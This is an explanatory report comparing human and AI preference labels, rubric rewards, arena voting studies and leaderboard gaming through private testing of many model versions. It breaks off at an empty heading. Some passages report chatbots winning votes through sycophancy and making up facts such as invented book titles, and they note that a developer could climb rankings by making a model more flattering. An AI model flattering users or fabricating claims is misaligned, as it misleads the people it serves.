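Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is error that varies from one label to the next, because an annotator is tired, misreads an answer or has unusual tastes. Bias is error that consistently pushes labels in the same direction. Lambert says he picked up the rule from early debates about AI feedback, so it is based on experience rather than measurement.

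Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each person, judging independently, picks it 70% of the time. An AI judge picks the better answer in 80% of pairs. In the other 20%, the worse answer is longer, and the judge picks it every time. The table shows how often a majority vote is right.

| Labels per pair | People | The same AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
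| 25 | 98% | 80% |

One AI label is better than one human label here, but the combined labels of five people are better than any number of AI labels. A developer doesn't have to buy 25 labels for every pair, because a reward model trained on many similar pairs averages out much of the noise. If an AI judge provides the labels, the reward model will also learn that judge's preference for length.

Real judges fall between these extremes. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $n$ judgements has variance

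$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. With $\rho = 0.2$, even a million judges leave a fifth of the original variance.

Human annotators share errors too. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on human comparisons in English and another on those in other languages. The English model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The other model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The annotators came from different companies and the prompts also differed, so the cause is unclear. But human labels evidently do not have low bias in every dataset.

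Developers can sometimes cancel a bias they know about. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest AI judge still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. To counter this, they had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A bias in taste is harder to remove. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories. In some pairs, AI wrote both stories, and in others, a person wrote the preferred one. Existing reward models did much worse on the second kind, which suggests that they tend to favour AI writing. Training a chatbot with them would do little to make it write more like a person.

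Disagreement between AI judges helps identify doubtful labels, but labels they agree on can still be wrong. For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people checked 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three AI judges had labelled. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label in 77.4% of the pairs on which the AI judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of those on which they had split, though both samples are small.

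### Replacing every human label

Starling Beta and Olmo 3 showed that preference training can work without human labels, but neither had an otherwise identical counterpart trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues trained such counterparts from the smallest version of PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. They used the usual method with a reward model, and the labels came either from an existing set made by people or from the largest version of PaLM 2. People judged the results without AI help.

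For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on AI labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two trained models directly, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on conversation, neither clearly different from an even split. It did better on safety, where people judged 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

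The AI labels did as well as human labels, even though they produced reward models that were worse at predicting people's choices. For helpful conversation, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 76.0% of choices correctly, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 67.8%. For summaries, mixing the two kinds of label was no better than using human labels alone. But the quality of the AI labels seemed to matter. Giving the AI judge more detailed instructions and asking it to reason first raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time.

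This is good evidence that AI labels can largely replace human ones on short, familiar tasks, but weaker evidence that nothing is lost. A test of this size could easily miss a true win rate of 52%, which would be worth 14 points on the arena's scale, twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Today's AI judges are much stronger than PaLM 2, which should reduce plain mistakes, though not necessarily differences in taste.

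### Sending people the hard cases

A developer can let an AI judge label everything and pay people to correct its likely mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft did this. GPT-4o labelled every pair of answers, and a reward model learned from its labels. If the reward model then scored the answer GPT-4o had chosen far above the one it had rejected, that suggested the label was right. When the rejected answer scored far higher, the team took the label to be a likely mistake and reversed it. People labelled less clear-cut pairs, drawn from those where the reward model gave GPT-4o's label little or no support. The team then retrained the reward model, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

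The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used in training | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| 6–7% human, on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

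On the conversations, GPT-4o's labels alone brought no gain, while human labels on the hard cases did better than human labels on everything. Xu and colleagues think the hard-case labels did better because their method also filtered out noisy pairs. At Lambert's prices, human labels for 6% of 100,000 pairs would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, though hard pairs probably cost more than average to label.

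The comparison calls for caution, partly because an AI judge scored the final results and its own biases affect them. The reward model also matched the human labels on Anthropic's conversations 91.8% of the time, far above the 72% to 76% that Lee and colleagues reached with human labels from the same source. Newer models may explain part of that gap, but the labels that Microsoft treated as human may also have been unusually easy to predict.

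Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much human checking helps when a developer cleans up existing preference data. Their initial reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of reward-model benchmarks. Adding pairs checked by AI judges raised the average by 0.1 points, while adding pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples with human labels raised it by 0.9 points more than AI checking alone. The team used this cheaper method to extend a modest amount of human work to a collection of 26 million pairs.

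In a further test, however, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by just 0.4. They raised it by 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. So most of the benefit came from people working with tools under strict instructions, and calling the data "human" hides how much AI went into it. The benchmarks also mix people's preferences with questions of fact, which search engines help answer.

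Which labels give better results can also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to label pairs automatically. With one training method, people preferred the model trained on the probe's labels 76.2% of the time over one trained on all 50,000 original labels, but with direct preference optimisation, the original labels did better.

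### What HelpSteer shows

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets support paying people for carefully collected judgements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators was only 0.489 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the team filtered the judgements, using the method it later applied to HelpSteer3, and dropped pairs with no clear winner. These figures fit the claim that human labels are noisy, although filtering by agreement also removes pairs on which people's tastes really differ.

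The team tested the labels on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the answer marked as better. The open model Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.0 when simply asked to judge, and GPT-4o scored 86.7. After training on about 7,000 well-checked human comparisons, the same Llama model scored 91.5. Adding people's ratings of single answers and the strength of their preferences, among other changes, raised its score to 94.1. Nvidia later dismissed RewardBench as out of date, partly because GPT-4 had decided some of the test's correct answers.

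For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on several datasets and evaluated the resulting models on two harder tests. The model trained on the English human comparisons scored 79.9 and 73.7, while the one trained on Skywork's earlier dataset, which mixed human and AI labels, scored 73.6 and 64.9. But the datasets also differed in their prompts, answers and size.

A fair test would keep Nvidia's pairs and change only the source of the labels. Nvidia has released the data, so a researcher could have a model relabel all 40,476 pairs for about $400 at Lambert's price, train one chatbot on each set of labels, and let people choose between the two.

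### Rubrics

A newer alternative gives the AI judge a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that score several qualities separately from those that consist of yes-or-no questions about the answer. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric checks that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture and period. It also checks whether the language is engaging, which is much closer to an ordinary judgement of taste.

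Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward with the formula

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the important one gets 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A developer can see why the answer lost marks, which a single preference label does not reveal.

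The team at Scale AI, a data company, trained a small model on medical conversations from HealthBench, a test that doctors helped to write. In the comparison below, the judge used the whole rubric to give one overall score, which had generally worked better than adding up scores for each criterion.

| What guided the training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
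| AI judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI could therefore write rubrics about as useful as the human ones if it had a good answer to work from. In this setting, experts may be more useful for supplying or approving those answers than for comparing pairs. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the main results. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which favours a model trained on them. Medical advice has facts to check, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a rubric can capture what makes people enjoy talking to a chatbot.

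### Is human data a lasting advantage?

Lambert reports that leading AI companies see human preference data as a "moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Their spending also suggests that they value human labels. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models and could have used them instead.

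But hiring specialists does not prove that human comparisons make a better chatbot, because companies also pay people to write prompts and to work on problems at the limit of what models can do. Some developers may also hire people for legal reasons, since OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled. The companies may have private experiments that justify the expense, but outsiders do not even know what mix of human and AI labels trained the latest models.

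It is also unclear why bought comparisons would give a lasting advantage, since a rival can hire annotators from the same suppliers. A rival can't buy another company's users, however, and Lambert suggests in *Lecture 7* that the advantage may come more from the prompts users send and the feedback they leave in passing. One example would be the choices ChatGPT users make between two answers. These choices cost OpenAI far less than $1 each and come from the people it wants to please, though training on them can also lead a chatbot to flatter users.

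Lambert doesn't expect AI feedback to ever completely replace human data, and he advises newcomers to start with AI labels and add human ones as they grow. He also says nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over real products or a chatbot's personality. Companies would have the most reason to pay for human data for these uses, because an AI judge's biases could do the most damage there.

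## What do people reward when they vote?

Arena voters value accuracy more than length or formatting, but a longer or better-formatted answer can still win if its errors are small or hard to notice. Surge AI, which sells expert-labelled data to AI developers, says instead that visitors skim two answers for two seconds and pick the one that looks more impressive. Its staff checked 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, published in June 2026, comes close to the opposite conclusion, based on 50,769 votes from people Prolific recruited. More effective answers won without the help of length or flattery about two and a half times as often as less effective answers won with that help.

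### Surge AI's 500 votes

In one of Surge AI's examples, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said that she speaks it on arriving in Oz. In another, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who used the round pan instead could have nearly twice as much batter as it should hold.

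Voters clearly got both of these wrong, but two examples can't show how common such mistakes are. For that, Surge AI relies on the 52%, but it doesn't report how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or how often the judges agreed. If the staff went looking for bad votes, the rate among ordinary votes could be far lower. Surge AI also calls the 52% "wrong", but when a judge and a voter disagree, the judge may be the one who is mistaken. As Miroyan, Wu and colleagues note in *Search Arena* (2025), only the person who wrote a prompt knows what she wanted from it.

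Surge AI's staff agreed with 48% of votes, but how low that is also depends on whether they counted ties. *VisionArena* (2024) describes an arena for questions about images, where three experts judged 100 battles that users had already voted on. Without ties, experts agreed with users 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. With ties, those figures fell to 56% and 59%. If Surge AI's staff counted ties, their 48% is somewhat worse than the 56% on VisionArena. If they didn't, it is no better than tossing a coin, and much worse than the 68% agreement between experts and users that Miroyan and colleagues report without ties, or the 73% to 83% that Chiang and colleagues report.

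The teams behind these arenas checked the votes themselves, on small samples, and had reasons to want the votes to look reliable. But Chiang and colleagues concede part of Surge AI's point. They found that experts agreed with one another more often than with voters, and they attribute most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

Surge AI gives no timings to support its claim about two seconds. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an arena that ran for four days at an AI research conference and online, and counted a vote only if enough time had passed for the voter to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes, 77% passed this and the arena's other checks. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. But people at a research conference probably read more carefully than most, and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a false one.

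The site filters its votes, so the claim that it has "no quality control" is wrong. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists bot detection, daily limits on votes from each internet address, and several other filters. But these mostly target bots, and none checks whether a voter noticed a false claim.

### What HUMAINE measured

Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary people judge well. HUMAINE, its continuing study of how people experience AI, had covered 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and US by June 2026. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method used in an earlier round with 28 models. Prolific paid participants £9 an hour and recruited set numbers from different age groups, ethnic groups and political parties. Each person chose a topic and sent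 the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. A language model checked for signs of low effort, such as one-word messages, and anyone who received three warnings had to leave. Participants then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

To find out what won votes, Prolific had a language model score the conversations on features such as sycophancy and how well the answers achieved the user's goal. It then used a regression much like the one for style control to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of winning. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that an answer scoring one standard deviation higher than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning. The adjusted ratios, unlike the pooled ones, account for the two models' overall strength. The last column of the table shows how often the higher-scoring answer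 would win if the two models were equally strong.

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Adjusted for model strength | Win rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

An advantage in achieving the user's goal counted for about twice as much as an equal advantage in flattery. Engaging answers and answers that addressed the user's situation also did better, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.31 and 1.21. Longer answers did slightly worse, as did answers that expressed a suitable amount of doubt (0.91).

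A 12% increase in the odds equals about 20 points on the arena's scale. Near the top of the ranking, a developer could gain several places by making a chatbot one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rivals in every battle, but that sycophancy would harm users.

Prolific says that about 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy came from weak models that happened to flatter, but this seems backwards. Weak models lose more often, so if they were the ones that flattered, ignoring model strength would make flattery look less rewarding than it is. Pooling should inflate the effect only if stronger models tended to score higher on sycophancy. Perhaps the language model that did the scoring counted some of their warmth as flattery.

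The headline ratio of 2.49 to 1 (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60) compares wins by answers that were more effective but not longer or more flattering with wins by answers that were less effective but longer or more flattering. It leaves out every vote in which the winner was both more effective and more flattering. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided on surface qualities rose from 6.6% towards 9%, while the gap between the two kinds of win narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. If these figures use the same definitions, the two kinds together make up only about a quarter of votes, and the recent ratio is below 2 to 1. Prolific attributes the change to the leading models becoming more alike in substance, so that surface qualities now settle more of the close contests.

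All of this depends on the language model's scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven language-model judges with arena voters, and all seven weighted length, engagement and bold type differently from the voters. The judge may also have taken "verbosity" to mean padding rather than word count. In that case, the result would mean that people dislike padding, though they might still like long answers.

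### Better answers that people like less

Prolific's language model gave reasoning models top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, yet people ranked them in the bottom half. Prolific thinks they came across as careful and clinical, and that people preferred an answer that "feels alive". But Petrova and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, was the overall favourite, and reasoning models generally did better than others in the arena for chatbots with web search that Miroyan and colleagues studied. People asking for research may value careful reasoning more than people who want a chat.

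Prolific could predict only about 66% of people's choices from the conversations, whichever method it used, when guessing would get 50%. Having a language model read both sides and name the likely winner changed this by only about a percentage point. Prolific also had a language model suggest reasons for people's choices, then score new conversations for those reasons without knowing the winner. Using these scores made the predictions slightly worse.

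The other 34% need not be random. People may respond to qualities that nobody has measured, or they may choose differently on another day. To find out, Prolific would have to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which it has not yet done. The limit is also less surprising given that experts and users agree 68% to 72% of the time, so even another person who reads both answers often fails to predict the choice.

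Prolific also argues that 66% is a natural limit because a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in people's five ratings, and it suspects the two figures are related. But a share of correct predictions and a share of variation are different quantities, with no general reason to be equal.

### How both studies can be right

HUMAINE does not refute Surge AI's complaint. An answer can seem to achieve the user's goal while containing a false claim, and Prolific's odds ratios do not cover bold type, headings or lists, which are a large part of that complaint. HUMAINE also differs from an arena, because Prolific recruited and paid the participants and made them talk to both models for several turns, while arena visitors choose to come and can vote after one answer.

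HUMAINE is also consistent with many bad votes. If less effective answers win on length or flattery 6.6% to 9% of the time, a set of 500 votes would contain 33 to 45 such cases. A critic could find enough examples for an article, but the share would still be far below 52%.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied accuracy and appearance together in 128,317 Arena battles from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much appeal an answer loses at each score below 10, holding length, formatting and the model that wrote it constant. Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but most of that effect came from avoiding bad errors.

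An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, or roughly three times as long, won 60% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. The table combines the estimates for accuracy and length to show how often a flawed answer would beat one with a perfect score, assuming a voter with average tastes and an average prompt.

| Accuracy of the flawed answer | Same length as the perfect answer | About three times as long |
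|---|---|---|
| 9 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 43% | 52% |
| 6 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |

Extra length can make up for a moderate fault but not for a serious one. The mistake about Dorothy's line may be one that length can hide. An answer as wrong as the one about cake pans should usually lose, though among millions of votes such answers will still win many times.

Voters also vary widely around the average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while a quarter give it at least 1.6 times the average weight. Some of this apparent indifference may reflect mistakes by the language model that scored the answers for accuracy. A second model put 81% of answers in the same broad band of low, middling or high accuracy, but the two often disagreed about the middling ones. Voters differ on presentation too. An answer with a table beats an otherwise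 identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the one without.

### Does formatting fool people?

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. With length, formatting and vocabulary otherwise held equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, in length with 8%, and in vocabulary variety, which voters can notice only by reading, with 17%. These differences are modest, since 11% higher odds would raise a 50% win rate to 52.6%.

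In an analysis of formatting alone, the advantage of bold type was 30% after one message from the user but only 7% after two or more. This may help explain why HUMAINE's voters, who had to send at least three messages, seem less easily impressed. But people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop. The advantage of longer answers also fell only from 11% to 8%, which could be chance, so the number of turns doesn't fully explain why longer answers won votes on both arenas but not in HUMAINE.

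Asking people to explain their choices might also make them less easily swayed by length. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared short role-play answers using detailed criteria and had to justify each preference. The longer answer won only 51% of the time, but the median difference in length was just three tokens, so length had little chance to matter.

Formatting may be part of what makes an answer good, so none of this shows that voters are wrong to like it. If formatting were mostly a distraction, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to benchmark scores. When Zilinskas and colleagues did this, agreement fell slightly on all seven benchmarks they used, by amounts that chance could explain. Removing the effects of length and vocabulary too moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places but did not clearly improve agreement. These studies only observed votes, so whether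 formatting makes an answer better remains an open question.

### Errors that voters cannot see

Voters have particular trouble judging sources. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. An increase of one standard deviation in supporting citations was associated with about 33% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in irrelevant citations with about 31% higher odds. Presumably few voters opened the links. These results are the best evidence for Surge AI's view that an answer can win by looking well researched.

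In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers checked the facts in 50 conversations. Only 12 answers made factual claims, but nine of those contained at least one error, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Many of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book title by a real author. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the chatbot and caught it making something up. Most people ask about subjects they know less well.

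Arena acknowledges that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, because checking claims by hand is slow. It has added an optional ranking for text and search that combines votes with a measure of factual accuracy.

### Who the voters are

LMArena describes its participants as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Outsiders can learn little more about them because the public vote data includes no demographic information. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group voters only by the language of their prompts.

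Arena voters do have some unusual tastes. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven collections of preference data, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Arena voters liked jokes and an informal tone, which annotators in several other collections disliked. Answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, even at equal length. Voters disliked refusals most, and refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In many of these cases, one model had correctly turned down a harmful request and the voter chose the one that complied.

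Votes against refusals affect training as well as rankings. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on arena votes, and it picked the right answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed 1,000 of the votes against refusals, it got 46.2% right, with no measurable loss on other tests. Some visitors presumably come to see what they can talk a chatbot into, and their votes are a poor guide to what most users want.

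The most active 1% of voters also cast 22% of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which followed 491,867 voters from May 2023 to August 2024. The true concentration is uncertain because the study used identifiers based on internet addresses, and several people can share an address or one person can use several.

The mix of voters can change a ranking even when demographic groups differ only slightly. In HUMAINE, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. But models next to each other in the ranking score so closely that a slight difference in preference across thousands of people can move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues found that Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among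 those aged 55 and over. If arena visitors are younger than chatbot users in general, the arena could rank such a model too high.

Voters also became harder to please. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. By August 2024 the average model on the site would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet visitors rejected both answers in 21% of battles, up from 19% at the start. Arena scores only compare models with one another, so they rose over this period even though visitors were no more likely to find an answer acceptable.

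## Can developers train and test their way up an arena ranking?

Developers can climb an arena ranking by privately testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best, or by training on the prompts and votes they collect on the site. Either method may also produce a chatbot that people actually prefer, so a rise in the ranking doesn't prove that a developer gamed it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that LMArena, as Arena was then called, had given a few large companies far more opportunity to do both than anyone else. LMArena disputed most of the charges. Both sides had something at stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and Arena now earns money from companies it ranks.

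### Twenty-seven private versions

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from an academic laboratory. Another 16 from Meta were on the site's separate ranking for images. Chatbots sometimes misstate who made them, so a few of these models may belong to other companies. The researchers could not see the models' private scores, so the count does not show that Meta released its highest-scoring version.

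*The Leaderboard Illusion* described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. But it also promised to state explicitly in future rules that developers may test several versions, which suggests the old rules had not made this clear. The practice was common. By its second anniversary, the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with about 400 public ones, according to LMArena's *two year celebration*.

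### How much can luck add?

Suppose a developer tests several versions that are all equally good and publishes only the highest score. Because of the winner's curse, that score will on average overstate the model's quality by

$$m_N \, s$$

where $s$ is the standard error of each score and $m_N$ is the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With an error of 10 points, the best of ten equal models looks about 15 points better than it is. With an error of 3 points, it looks about 5 points better.

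The November 2026 ranking shows roughly what size of standard error is realistic. The leader's interval of ±10 points, from 4,262 votes, implies a standard error of about 5 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,100 votes, close to Arena's minimum for listing a model. A standard error of 3 points requires more than 10,000 votes.

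Real versions also differ in how much people like them. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the highest measured score is on average $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ above the group's mean. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. The table applies this to ten versions.

| True spread $\tau$ | Measurement error $s$ | Apparent lead of the best version | Real part | Luck |
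|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 1 |

Much of the dispute was about these two quantities. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and found that testing ten versions would add about 100 points. A gain that large would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than measurement error alone would produce on the site. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance themselves and that this choice determined the whole result. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation did not separate choosing a better model, which a good ranking should help developers do, from choosing one that scored well by luck.

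The objection is sound. Singh and colleagues now fit the Bradley-Terry model in their simulation and report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper still gives a gain of 100 points from ten versions. Even a 50-point gain implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Unless each simulated version received very few votes, most of that gain must come from real differences between versions.

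LMArena's own simulation, based on real arena data, found that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raised the score by about 11 points. LMArena called this gain minimal, but scores at the top are so close that 11 points would have lifted the fourth-place model of November 2026 to second. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a higher estimate of 56 points for 27 versions, from an analysis of variation that ordinary confidence intervals leave out, such as the choice of judge and the design of prompts.

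Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen asked how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead was no longer convincing. They fitted scores to 135,632 public arena battles between 52 models. The first-place model led the second, from the same company, by 2.47 standard errors. That is enough to pass an ordinary test of whether a lead is real, but not if the leader was the best of 27 hidden versions, for which a simple correction would require about 2.9. One lead further down the ranking, of 3.9 standard errors, passed under every correction, but most of the other leads near the top were too small to pass even without one.

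They also found that the errors in two models' arena scores were roughly independent, even when the models came from the same company, because different people vote on each. On a fixed benchmark, models from the same company answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors in their scores are correlated. Testing many versions therefore gives a developer more chances of a lucky score on an arena than on a benchmark with the same measurement error.

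### Two identical models on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the site itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

LMArena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21 points. At that precision, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The ranking program was working as it should, but a developer who could publish the higher score and hide the lower one would still have passed four rivals by luck.

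The second test used two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated them about equally, but they scored 1,097 and 1,059 in the arena, with nine models between them. Chance would produce a gap of 38 points only about 3% of the time at this precision, so visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. If other users share that preference, Cohere would have served them better by releasing that version.

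### What new votes wash out

LMArena's best answer is that visitors keep voting after a model's release. Suppose luck overstates a score by 11 points after 3,000 private votes. If LMArena pools those with 3,000 new votes, the overstatement falls to about 5.5 points, and after 27,000 new votes it is about 1. If LMArena drops the private votes, the overstatement disappears at once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that private testing gives no advantage from luck when the public score uses only new votes.

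The rules have moved part of the way towards this. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that May, a score was "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September Arena extended the warning, now worded "preliminary", to every model that had first appeared on the site under a code name. The newer policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires "enough" new votes without giving a number, and does not commit Arena to dropping the earlier votes. New votes also come too late for the launch, when a high rank attracts the most attention and the overstatement is largest.

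A developer can also benefit from luck without private tests, by entering several nearly identical models in the public ranking. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from January 2026, and some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes.

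They propose making each developer rank its own models. A model could then score no higher than any model its developer placed above it. If a developer submits two identical copies, the one listed first keeps its own score and the other can at most match it, so the second copy doesn't improve the developer's chance of winning. The drawback is that an unlucky score for a company's flagship would also hold down the scores of its cheaper models. A company that cares most about a cheaper model might list it first to protect it.

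*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the winner's curse affects any list sorted by score, so some luck would remain even if every developer submitted one model and tested it once. Preference rankings are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026).

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over an arena rank arose mainly from a difference between two versions of a model, not from luck. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Its answers were expressive and full of emojis. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The released version wrote plainer answers, and when LMArena added it a few days later, it came 32nd.

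LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

The problem was that the rank belonged to a chatbot the public could not use. More votes would not have solved this, because visitors did prefer the experimental version. The case also suggests how far a developer can move a model up the ranking by changing its manner. But the public does not know how the training of the two versions differed, so the 30-place difference cannot be used to measure what preference data contributed.

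Arena's rules now address the mismatch. A developer that wants a score at launch, before its model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has retested it.

### Who gets the data

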